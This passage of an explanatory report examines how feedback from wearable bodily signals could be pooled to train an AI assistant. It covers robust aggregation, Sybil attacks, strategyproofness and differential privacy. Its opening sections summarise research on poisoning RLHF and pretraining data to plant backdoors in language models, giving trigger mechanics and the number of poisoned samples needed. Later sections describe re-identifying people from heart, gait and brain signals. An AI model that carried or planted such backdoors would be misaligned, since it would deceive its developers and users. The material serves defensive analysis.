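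The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. After training, it wrote insecure computer code in 60% of its answers, but it mostly reverted to true answers about wags and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. With another common training method, the model chose the false statement about wags in only 11% of multiple-choice answers. The main results come from an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Commercial developers may have safeguards that the experiment didn't include.

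In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) corrupted the human feedback used in RLHF to try to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a secret word appears. Corrupting 0.5% of the preference data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. But the final chatbot picked up the backdoor only when about 5% of the data was corrupt. A large company might find this reassuring, because an attacker would have to corrupt about 50,000 comparisons out of a million.

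Later work suggests that a low percentage of corrupted data is less reassuring than it seemed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models on ordinary text mixed with a few corrupted documents. 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that produced gibberish, but 100 were not. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In separate tests on the later stage of training models to follow instructions, the number of corrupted examples needed also changed little when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

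A pooled average works differently from training on these corrupted documents, because more honest data dilutes the attack. If 250 people in a pool of a million each shift their reading by half the scale, the average moves by about 0.0001 of the scale. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive a company's full safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened them.

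Checking each stage of training separately may not be enough. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model comply with harmful requests when a secret phrase appeared. They corrupted the examples that teach the model to follow instructions, the preference data used in RLHF, or both. When they corrupted only the instruction examples, later training on clean preferences almost completely suppressed the backdoor. Corrupting 5% of the preference data alone also failed, but corrupting both sets produced a working backdoor. A wristband company also collects data at two stages, first to train its decoder and then its assistant. Nobody has shown that attacks on those two stages would combine in the same way, but it would be unwise to assume that they can't.

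Outside the laboratory, the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day after it posted racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users. Part of the problem was that Tay would repeat whatever people told it to, so it is weak evidence about what a group can teach a model. Some people do want to interfere with AI training today. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 actions against AI in the posts they studied, and text from tools built to sabotage training data had entered a public web archive that many AI developers use. But only 4.6% of the actions in the communities devoted to the conflict involved deliberately false data, and the tools targeted text that developers collect from the web, not user feedback.

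None of these works reports a flooding attack on a system trained on bodily signals. There has been little to attack so far, because the robot and game experiments had no pooled signal. A large wristband company would have a pooled signal, and probably also a model that predicts readings from text. If only 30 users ever asked about a subject, that model would learn how people feel about it almost entirely from those 30.

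## Limiting extreme and coordinated input

Before a company computes the pooled signal, it can reduce the weight of extreme or coordinated readings. The simplest methods come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few extreme values can't ruin. Engineers use these methods to limit the effect of faulty sensors. A wristband company would want them to stop the 30 users who react at −40 to the new answers about mixed weddings from outweighing the 970 who react at +1. It would also have to check how the methods affect readings from the 30 users who get migraines from the flashing screen.

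### Clipping, trimming and medians

To clip readings, the company chooses a range and moves every value outside it to the nearest limit. With a range of −5 to 5, each objector's −40 becomes −5, and the total is

$$970 \times 1 + 30 \times (-5) = 820$$

so the assistant keeps its new answers. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. If the company drops 5% from each end, it discards all 30 objectors along with 70 mildly pleased users, and the remaining 900 average +1. The median, which is the middle reading in order of size, is also +1.

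The rules differ in how large a group must be to determine the outcome. The last column assumes 1,000 users, where each group member reacts at −40 and everyone else at +1.

| Rule | Result with 30 objectors | Objectors needed to reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −230 | 25 |
| Sum after clipping to [−5, 5] | +820 | 167 |
| Mean after trimming 5% from each end | +1 | 72 |
| Median | +1 | 501 |

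Clipping also removes most of the incentive to provoke outrage. An objector who already reacts at −5 would have no more influence at −40, so the group's leader gains nothing by showing her alarming videos, although recruiting more members still helps him. The company has to choose the limits, and here any limit beyond about 32 would still let the objectors control the outcome.

All three rules also keep the flashing screen, with the same figures. After clipping, a migraine counts no more than an irritation at −5, and under the median it doesn't count at all. The plain sum removed the screen because it included how much the patients suffered, which is the information robust rules discard in order to keep the wedding answers.

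### Limiting each person's pull

A median can also fail badly when few people react. If the only users with strong feelings about a small religious sect are 30 people who want to change what the assistant says about it, the median reading is theirs. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, deal with this problem for online voting, where most people score only a few of the items. Their regularised median is the value of z that makes this expression smallest:

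$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - s_i|$$

Here s_i is person i's reading, and L is a small number that the designer chooses. The result behaves like a weight on a spring. Each person pulls it towards their own reading with the same force, however far away the reading is, and the spring pulls it back towards zero. It settles at L times the difference between the number of people pulling up and the number pulling down, unless it reaches somebody's reading first, in which case it stops there.

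With L at 0.01, the 30 people who care about the sect can move the result only to −0.3, whereas the plain median would be −40. For the wedding answers, 970 people pull the result up and 30 pull it down. The difference of 940 would allow a result of 9.4, but the result stops at +1, where the majority's readings are. Removing any one person changes the result by at most L, which also makes it easier to hide that person's contribution when the company wants differential privacy.

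The pull towards zero can hide harm to a small group. If a change in how the assistant reads text aloud distresses 30 blind users at −40 and nobody else reacts, the company again sees −0.3.

Allouah and colleagues also designed a clipped average whose range widens as more people take part. With L at 0.01 and 1,000 users, the range in the wedding case is −1.5 to 3.5 and the average is about +0.9. But if the company grows and the proportions stay the same, the objectors win again at about 13,300 users, because the lower limit falls below −32. The rule restricts what one person can do, but the objectors are 3% of users, so their number grows with the company. The same effect would help the migraine patients, because the company would finally remove the screen.

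In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, the team's full voting method, which also puts people's scores on a common scale, coped better with malicious voters when L was small, and it lost only a little accuracy when everyone was honest. However, the honest voters all had the same underlying preferences, so the results don't show how the method handles real disagreement.

### Discounts for people who act together

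A company that thinks the objectors are acting together could count them as a group. If it gives the group a weight equal to the square root of its size, the 30 have the influence of about 5.5 people:

$$970 - \sqrt{30} \times 40 \approx 751$$

The new answers stay. The square root is a compromise between counting the group as a single person, which would give +930, and counting its members separately, which gives −230. The outcome also depends on who counts as a group. If the company treated the 970 as a group too, their weight would fall to about 31, and the total would be about −188.

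Discounts of this kind come from quadratic funding, a method for sharing out grant money that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, proposed. People donate to projects they value, and each project receives an amount proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

where c_i is person i's donation. A hundred people who give $1 each bring in $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings in only $100. A sponsor pays the difference between the donations and the total.

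The formula rewards broad support, but two people who cooperate can exploit it. If each gives a large sum to a fake project and they share the proceeds, the subsidy grows in line with what they put in. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a remedy on a research forum. Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, splits the subsidy into a part for every pair of donors and multiplies each part by

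$$k_{ij} = \frac{M}{M + T_{ij}}$$

T_ij measures how much people i and j have given to the same projects, and the designer sets M. If M is $10 and two people each give $10 to one project, the factor is one half and they earn a subsidy of $10. If they each give $990, the factor drops to 1% and they earn $19.80. With M at $10, no pair can earn more than $20, so 30 people acting together can extract at most $8,700, however much they contribute.

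A wristband company could measure how often each pair of users reacts strongly in the same direction, and give less weight to pairs that nearly always do. But the migraine patients would also react alike whenever the screen flashed. If their records matched as closely as the objectors' did, this method would reduce both groups' weight equally.

*Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) proposed collusion-resistant versions of quadratic funding that reward agreement between different social groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes the version that Gitcoin, a grants platform for open-source software, has adopted. For each pair of groups, an algorithm adds up a project's donations from people who belong only to the first group and, separately, from people who belong only to the second. It multiplies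 the two sums, takes the square root and adds the result to the project's subsidy.

Suppose there are two groups with no members in common and a project receives $900. If all the money comes from one group, the project gets no subsidy. If each group gives $450, the subsidy before scaling is $900. If one gives $800 and the other $100, it is about $566.

Miller and his co-authors defend this design with an argument similar to Dworkin's worry about double counting. They imagine one project that benefits only a man whose many friends donate out of kindness, and another that benefits two people without such friends. Under ordinary quadratic funding, the first project can receive almost the whole budget. They measure welfare by what each person gets for herself, so the friends' kindness shouldn't increase the man's share.

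Gitcoin had little information about its donors' social lives, so it treated the donors to each project as a group. Of 38 funding rounds since late 2023, 32 used the new algorithm or blended it with the old one. All eight round managers interviewed thought it distributed money better, but one complained that donors who had independently reached the same view of which projects were good ended up with less influence. Eight volunteers are a small sample, but the complaint fits the design, which puts donors who choose the same projects in the same groups.

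### Approval from people who usually disagree

In the Community Notes program, users of the social network X write notes that correct posts or add context. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, a note appears publicly only if enough contributors from different ideological sides rate it as helpful. This is a bridging method, which favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree.

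X has published the algorithm. In simplified form, it predicts how user u will rate note n:

$$\text{rating}_{un} \approx \mu + b_u + b_n + f_u f_n$$

The average of all ratings is μ, and b_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The algorithm estimates the user's outlook f_u and the note's slant f_n from past ratings, so users don't have to state their politics. The product of f_u and f_n is large when the outlook matches the slant. The remaining approval is b_n, and X publishes the note if b_n is high enough.

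Suppose 900 raters lean one way and 100 the other. The larger side rates one note 0.9 on average and the smaller side rates it 0.1, while both sides rate another note 0.7. A plain average would favour the one-sided note, by 0.82 to 0.70. The bridging method attributes that note's lead to its slant and favours the note that both sides like, so neither side can win just by having more raters.

If the company used yes-or-no votes, the wedding answers and the flashing screen would both pass easily, since 970 users from every side approve of each. With readings, the result would depend on the users' histories. If the objectors have reacted alike to many earlier answers, the algorithm attributes their −40 to their outlook and no longer counts it against the change. But migraine patients may also have reacted alike before, to animations and bright backgrounds. The algorithm can't distinguish a shared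 illness from a shared ideology if both produce the same pattern, so it would discount the patients' pain as though it were an opinion. Readings from patients with no such history would be more likely to count.

Requiring agreement also lets each side block a result. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated coordinated raters who marked down only helpful notes with a particular slant. With enough of these raters, the system stopped publishing those notes but treated all others as before. This attack required a larger share of bad raters than disrupting the system indiscriminately, and it was easier to detect because fewer notes with the targeted slant were published.

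These methods need very different amounts of information about the people in the pool:

| Method | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|
| Clipping, trimmed mean, median | One reading from each real person |
| Regularised median | The same, and a sensible neutral value |
| Pairwise discount | How every pair of people has reacted in the past |
| Discount by group | Which groups each person belongs to, and how strongly |
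| Bridging | Each person's past reactions to many items that others also saw |

### False accounts and proof of a real person

Each of these limits applies per account, so anyone who can open accounts for free can get round it. Under the regularised median, 941 false accounts reacting at −40, together with the 30 objectors, would outnumber the 970, and a few thousand more could move the result to −40. Buterin's limit on subsidies grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so 30 accounts can extract $8,700 and 300 can extract $897,000. An attacker could fool a bridging method by having half of his accounts vote with one side and half with the other for several months, then having all of them approve the same item.

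Checking identities would stop most of this. The check usually requires an official document, which links a person's bodily reactions to her legal name and creates a database that hackers would want to steal. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Other systems scan the face or the iris, and nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Buterin suggests giving an account less influence when it is less certain to belong to a unique person. This is milder than excluding the account, but it would give less influence to refugees and others without papers.

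Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. A trusted organisation could check a person once and issue her a single credential. She could then prove to the wristband company that she holds a credential without revealing which one. The company would still need a permanent pseudonym for her if it used pairwise discounts or bridging, since both rely on past reactions. Even under a pseudonym, a long record of what alarmed or pleased her could reveal her religion, sexuality or illnesses, and perhaps her name.

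The company could also use attested sensors, which contain a chip that signs each reading with a secret key so that the server can verify that the reading came from a genuine device. An attacker would then have to buy hardware. If a wristband costs $50, 941 of them cost about $47,000, and each needs a living wearer. This is expensive for a prankster, but a government or a large company could easily afford it.

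If every wristband has its own key, the company can use the signatures to track each device. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins, avoids this by having at least 100,000 devices share a key. But someone who extracts the key from one chip can then imitate any device that shares it. Attestation also doesn't stop people from changing their readings with beta blockers or slow breathing, and it doesn't verify who is wearing the wristband. Neither kind of check affects the 30 objectors, who are real customers with genuine sensors.

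### Making exaggeration pointless

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Kleine Buening's team proved that, with k people, such a method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. They also designed a compromise algorithm, which estimates how much each person values each feature of the AI's behaviour and how uncertain each estimate is. It takes the median across people for each feature, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result given that uncertainty.

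Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a person can still gain a little by lying, but that the possible gain shrinks as she supplies more comparisons. Four times as many comparisons cut it by about half. The loss in average welfare is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

with d features, k people and n comparisons from each person. The k in front of the second root makes the method demanding. To stop that term from growing when the number of people doubles, each person has to make about four times as many comparisons.

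The proof assumes that developers can adjust each feature of the AI's behaviour independently, which is rarely quite true. It also assumes that the median is close to the average in a large group. In the wedding and migraine cases the median is +1 and the average is −0.23, and adding more people in the same proportions doesn't bring them closer.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues showed more precisely who loses out when a method resists lying. They model a person's preferences as a weighted sum of an answer's features. They prove that a method is strategyproof if it settles each question by a separate vote in which more support for an option never hurts it. A voter's influence then depends only on which side she takes, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Under some conditions, ordinary RLHF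 approaches such a method as people's choices become perfectly consistent.

One method of this type answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. Under this method, the company's new screen flashes 97% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the method's welfare loss has no upper limit, and that the worst case arises when a small group, like the migraine patients, has a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. This pattern didn't generally arise in the team's four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, and the losses were moderate. But those datasets record choices, and bodily pain might produce the pattern more often.

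Methods that resist lying can also be less accurate when everybody is honest. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study people who report facts such as whether a road is congested. They prove that the median keeps making avoidable errors at a steady rate, because it never gives full weight to the most accurate person. In their method, everyone starts with the same weight, and the platform adjusts the weights after it learns the true answer. People then do best by being truthful, and the average avoidable error shrinks towards zero over time.

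The method works because sensors in the road eventually show whether there was a traffic jam. The wristband company couldn't use it for feelings, because no such measurement exists for how a user felt about an answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to the older alternative of paying people in a way that makes honest answers profitable even when nobody can check them. In one such scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and earns more if her answer is more common than people predicted. The company could use this scheme to ask whether the screen had hurt anyone, but it would have to question people again instead of relying on the wristband's signals.

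### People harmed together react together

Whether the company should discount similar reactions from different people depends on what it uses the readings for. If it treats them as evidence on a common question, such as whether an answer is accurate, 30 people repeating the same rumour add little more than one would. But if each reading represents somebody's pain, 30 migraines are 30 times as bad as one, even if a single screen caused them all. A commenter on Buterin's proposal drew the same distinction, between voters who report pain and voters who make decisions.

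Discounting correlated pain signals has the perverse effect of giving less weight to people who are hurt by the same thing. The more reliably flashing screens cause migraines, the more closely the patients' readings agree, and the less each patient counts. The same would happen to workers who breathe the same fumes, or to deaf users when an update breaks the captions.

Buterin conceded on the forum that his scheme disadvantages genuinely strong preferences more than the original formula does. He argued that this is often good, because close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate and need less subsidy. That defence is reasonable for grants, but it doesn't apply to 30 patients who have never met and are connected only because the same light makes them ill.

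Excluding people who look unreliable can also change the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may have been better, but they depended on someone's choice of filter. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats manipulation by annotators as a problem of both how developers collect feedback and how they combine it. Most replies to the objection from shared harm involve collecting more than a number.

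Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while ensuring that nobody falls below a set minimum. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested the method on the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot answers. Ordinary RLHF left some of them worse off than a system that chose at random, and setting a minimum prevented this. Average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mostly because protecting a few people greatly reduced the welfare of others.

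If the company sets a floor of −5 for every user, it has to remove both the flashing screen and the new wedding answers, since the objectors to those answers also react at −40. The minority then decides both cases, rather than the majority as with clipping and medians. A floor on each user's average would still permit a −40 migraine from one message in eight if the other seven had no effect.

The company could also handle severe pain separately, by clipping the readings that go into the reward and sending the extreme ones to staff to investigate. The main difficulty is false alarms, since severe pain is rare and decoders are unreliable. Repeated readings can help, because the same patients tend to react each time. Suppose a decoder detects 80% of migraines and gives a false alarm for 10% of other readings, and each user sees the flashing screen five times. On average, about 22 of the 30 patients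 will trigger at least four alarms, while fewer than one of the other 970 users will. This assumes that false alarms are independent from one occasion to the next, which isn't true for anyone whose sensor consistently misreads her.

Because the same search would also find the objectors, a cluster of strong reactions is better used to trigger an investigation than to justify an automatic discount. Investigators could check when the accounts were opened, ask the users what was wrong, and test the screen on volunteers who don't know which version they have. This work is slow, so a small team could handle only the largest clusters, and its members would bring their own views about whose distress was reasonable.

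The company can sometimes learn more by offering people an individual remedy. It could let any user turn off the flashing or go back to the old wedding answers. The patients' readings should recover once their own screens stop flashing. If the objectors' readings recover too, the company can satisfy everyone. If they stay at −40 because other people still receive the new answers, the company learns that the objectors are reacting to how others live, without having to ask about their motives. But this remedy isn't available when everyone has to share one result, and a woman angry about unequal pay would rightly stay angry however the company changed her own settings.

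People also need a way to appeal when the company has reduced the weight of their readings. The company has to tell them that it has done so and why, which also teaches organised groups how to avoid detection. Appeals favour people who are organised. The objectors have a leader who can write a letter on behalf of all 30, while each patient may think she is the only one with a headache. A successful appeal by one patient should therefore restore the weight for everyone whose readings show the same pattern.

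## What differential privacy protects and what it leaves open

A pseudonym doesn't fully protect the people in the wristband company's records, because a recording of someone's heart, walk or brain can identify them without a name. The recording can also reveal an irregular heartbeat, early Parkinson's disease or epilepsy, sometimes before the person knows. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, reduces part of this risk.

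### Recognising people by heart, walk and brain

*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an attacker could identify people from anonymous electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers combined five public datasets covering just over 100 people, most of them heart patients. In the test, the attacker has some people's recordings with their names attached, perhaps from a leak, and trains a model to recognise those people. The model then matches each anonymous recording to a name or labels it as a stranger's. It was right 74% of the time when the attacker didn't know who was in the public data, and 72% of the time when the researchers distorted the recordings with noise.

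The attack would be less reliable in a large population. At the best setting that Wang and colleagues found, the model wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to known people and failed to recognise 12.8% of the known people. In a database of 1,000 people that included 10 known to the attacker, it would recognise about 9 of the 10 and misidentify about 154 strangers. The datasets also came from different machines, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the equipment. But an attacker who already knows that a particular person is in a small dataset has a much easier task.

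Most wristbands measure the pulse with light instead of recording an ECG, but that offers little reassurance about privacy. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025), a review, reports that studies identified people with high accuracy from small fragments of fitness-tracker data without names. *Multi-site PPG* (2026), which describes a dataset of optical pulse recordings, warns that such signals may reveal sensitive information about people's bodies and behaviour.

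The motion sensor in a wristband or phone can identify people too. *Prayer-Gait-Auth* (2026) cites two systems that recognise people by their walk with 94.3% and 98.5% accuracy. Phones use such systems to check whether the person carrying them is the owner, which is easier than picking a stranger out of thousands. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (2025) attempts the harder task, using wrist recordings from about 16,000 people in US health surveys. The researchers first had to separate walking from everything else people did while wearing the device.

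In the best-known study of brain recordings, *Functional Connectome Fingerprinting*, Emily Finn and colleagues (2015) matched brain scans of 126 people taken on different days and were right more than 90% of the time. Maria Ruiz-Blondet and colleagues (2016) correctly identified all 50 participants from their EEG responses to a set of pictures. Both studies took place in laboratories, where people sat or lay still. A headband worn on a train would give a much noisier signal.

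### A limit on what one person can change

Differential privacy applies to a procedure that turns a dataset into a result, such as an average or a trained model, and that includes some randomness. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are the same except for one person's data. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

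Whatever the company publishes would therefore have been nearly as likely if that person's readings had been different. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a user had a panic attack on Tuesday. The formula limits how sure he can become after seeing the published result, even if he already knows everyone else's readings:

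| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability he can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

Many practical methods add a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side, which allows the limit to fail with a small probability. Researchers usually set δ below one divided by the number of people in the data.

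*Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites a US government guide, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), for the view that an ε of 1 or less gives strong privacy. When the standards institute NIST announced the guide, it gave the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify anyone in a database. The table shows that an attacker can learn a fair amount even at ε = 1, so customers should doubt such a promise.

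The simplest way to publish a number privately is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|z|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here b is the scale of the noise, which is also its average size. The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that one person's data can change the answer before noise is added. A shift of Δ changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε.

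Suppose the company averages stress scores from 1,000 users after clipping each one to the range from 0 to 1. One person can change the average by at most 0.001, which is called the sensitivity. With ε = 1, the noise also needs a scale of 0.001, and it will exceed 0.003 only about 5% of the time, so the company could easily see a difference of 0.02 between two versions of its assistant. Without clipping, a single reading could be arbitrarily large, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide it.

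### The cost of publishing every day

Privacy loss accumulates. If the company publishes two results about the same people, one with a budget of ε₁ and the other with ε₂, the two together have a budget of ε₁ + ε₂. This rule is called basic composition. A company that wants to publish an average every day for a year with a total budget of 1 can therefore spend only 1/365 each day:

$$b = \frac{0.001}{1/365} = 0.365$$

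The average score has to be between 0 and 1, so noise of this size swamps it, and a difference of 0.02 is invisible.

Tracking the accumulated privacy loss more precisely reduces the noise needed. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) mentions two methods that do this, Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy. With bell-shaped noise and a small δ, the noise needed for each release grows with roughly the square root of the number of releases instead of the number itself. For a δ of one in 100,000, the standard deviation of each day's noise falls from 0.52 to about 0.07, which is still too much noise to detect a difference of 0.02 in a day.

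The company could add less noise by publishing less often. If it averages each user's readings over a month and publishes 12 results a year, basic composition gives a noise scale of only 0.012. A million users would cut the sensitivity to a thousandth of what it was, so even daily results would need a noise scale of only 0.000365. Differential privacy therefore works much better for a very large company than for a hospital ward or a small trial.

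A privacy budget (ε) also means little unless the company explains what it covers. A watch that calculates a stress score every three minutes produces 480 scores a day, and if each score has its own budget of 0.1, the budget for one person's day adds up to 48. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) protects a single ECG recording, so under basic composition, the guarantee for a patient with ten recordings in the data has an ε ten times the published value.

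### One faker and thirty objectors

Clipping limits each person's effect on the model, including that of anyone who fakes their signals. The added noise hides a faked contribution but does not correct it.

The guarantee weakens for groups. If D″ differs from D in the data of k people, then

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(M(D'') \in S)$$

With ε = 1, the 30 people who object to mixed weddings could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e³⁰, or about ten trillion, which is no limit in practice. Lowering ε to 0.01 would reduce this maximum to 1.35, but with 1,000 users, the noise would then have a scale of 0.1, five times the difference between the two versions of the assistant. An attacker with 30 false accounts would have the same influence as the 30 objectors.

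If privacy protection kept any group of 30 people from noticeably changing the result, the 30 migraine patients in severe pain couldn't noticeably change it either. The company could publish a separate average for the patients, but one person can change an average of 30 scores by up to 1/30. With ε = 1, the noise would have a scale of 0.033, which is 33 times the scale for the whole pool.

### When each device adds its own noise

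In these examples, the company collects everyone's true readings and adds noise to the result. This arrangement is called central privacy, and it requires users to trust the company with their raw data. Under local privacy, each device adds noise before it sends anything, so the company never receives a true reading. Google and Apple have used local privacy to collect statistics from people's devices.

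The classic method is randomised response. Suppose that each wristband reports 1 if its wearer is distressed and 0 if she isn't, but that it tells the truth only with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise sends the opposite. With ε = 0.1, p is 52.5%, so a single report reveals almost nothing. The company can still estimate the number of distressed users by converting each report y into a corrected value:

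$$c = \frac{y - (1-p)}{2p - 1}$$

A report of 1 becomes about 10.5 and a report of 0 becomes about −9.5. A distressed user with an unaltered device adds 0.525 × 10.5 − 0.475 × 9.5 = 1 on average, and a calm user adds 0. An attacker can alter his device to skip the random step and always send 1. Each of his reports then adds about 10.5, more than ten times what a distressed user adds on average.

Suppose a million users send reports, 20% of them are distressed, and a tenth of the calm users (80,000 people) alter their devices to always send a 1. The estimate of distress would rise from 20% to 104%, which is impossible, so the company would notice. A smaller attack is more dangerous. If 20,000 calm users altered their devices, the estimate would rise to 41%, compared with 22% if they only faked distress and left their devices alone. The random noise from unaltered devices has a standard deviation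 of just one percentage point here, so it wouldn't hide the increase, but the company couldn't tell the attack from a real rise in distress. It also couldn't identify the attackers from a single report each, because the unaltered devices of 47.5% of calm users also send a 1.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that this weakness isn't peculiar to randomised response. It affects every local method in which devices send their reports without further exchanges with the server. Strong local privacy makes each report almost independent of the truth, so the company has to magnify small differences between reports, and it magnifies false reports along with true ones. If m of n users are attackers, they can shift an estimated average by roughly

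$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon n}$$

compared with m/n if they only lie about their data. The problem grows when there are more possible answers. To estimate how often people give each of d answers, the largest share of attackers that any such method can withstand is about ε/√d. With ε = 0.5 and 100 possible answers, that comes to about 5%, ignoring constant factors.

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction for the preference labels used to train chatbots, which an attacker can corrupt before or after the privacy step.

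Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that devices randomise correctly, for instance by attestation. An attested wristband would have to prove both that it was genuine and that it ran the right program. They also recommend cryptographic methods that produce the result of central privacy without giving anyone the raw data. In one of these, shuffling, an intermediary mixes everyone's reports so that the company can't see who sent which. Each report then needs less noise, and a false one is magnified less.

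### Private training from preferences

A trained model also counts as a published result, because people can study its answers for traces of the training data. DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, computes how each training example would adjust the model, limits the size of each adjustment, averages them and adds noise, much as the company does with its stress scores.

DP-SGD works poorly for preference training. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model with three billion parameters, using a privacy budget of 16, which gives weak protection. The model favoured the answer that people had preferred in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without differential privacy, and training took six times as long.

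Jiang and colleagues get better results by hiding only which answer the person chose and treating the question and both answers as public. Reversing that choice changes the training adjustment along a single direction, which depends only on the texts, so noise in every other direction is unnecessary. Their method randomly rescales each comparison's contribution so that the errors cancel out on average. With ε = 1, accuracy was 63.6%, about one percentage point below the same model trained without privacy. They also tried to recover people's choices from the trained models. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, the attack had an advantage of 9.8 percentage points on examples from the training data after ordinary training, and almost none after private training with ε = 0.5.

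The wristband company couldn't treat its conversations as public. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco area who asks a chatbot about changing his Parkinson's medication. The question might identify him even if nobody knew which answer he liked. Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole record, but add noise only while training the reward model. Anything that developers later compute from a private result, without going back to the data, stays equally private. They can therefore use the finished reward model to choose among a chatbot's answers without using up more of the privacy budget.

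Cho and Sun's reward model picked the preferred answer 58.9% of the time with ε = 0.5 and 59.7% with ε = 2. Two methods that add noise while training the chatbot itself reached only 52% to 53%. The comparison isn't quite equal, since a reward model gives each answer a score, while the other methods were judged by the probability the chatbot assigned to each answer. Cho and Sun trained only the last layer of their reward model, which probably explains why a larger ε helped so little.

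Both studies protect one comparison or conversation at a time, but a regular user supplies hundreds. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) protect everything that one person contributes. If someone makes 50 comparisons under a total privacy budget of 3, each comparison gets a budget of 0.06. Randomised response would then record their true choice only 51.5% of the time, and the 2q − 1 rule gives a measured difference between good and bad answers that is 3% of the true one.

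The paper's own method averages the adjustments from each user's comparisons, removes users whose average is far from most others', and then adds noise. Removing those users reduces the amount of noise needed. In tests on summarising online posts, with 1,800 simulated users who each contributed 50 comparisons, every private method did worse than the model before preference training when ε was 3. When ε was 8, an AI judge preferred the new method's summaries to that earlier model's 63% of the time.

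| Source | What each budget covers | ε | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD | A whole training example | 16 | 55% accuracy | 64% without privacy |
| Jiang and colleagues, new method | One choice between answers | 1 | 63.6% accuracy | 64.8% without privacy |
| Jiang and colleagues, new method | One choice between answers | 0.5 | 59.4% accuracy | 64.8% without privacy |
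| Cho and Sun | A whole training example | 0.5 | 58.9% accuracy | 52–53% for other private methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | All 50 of a person's choices | 8 | Wins 63% of comparisons | 50% would mean no improvement |

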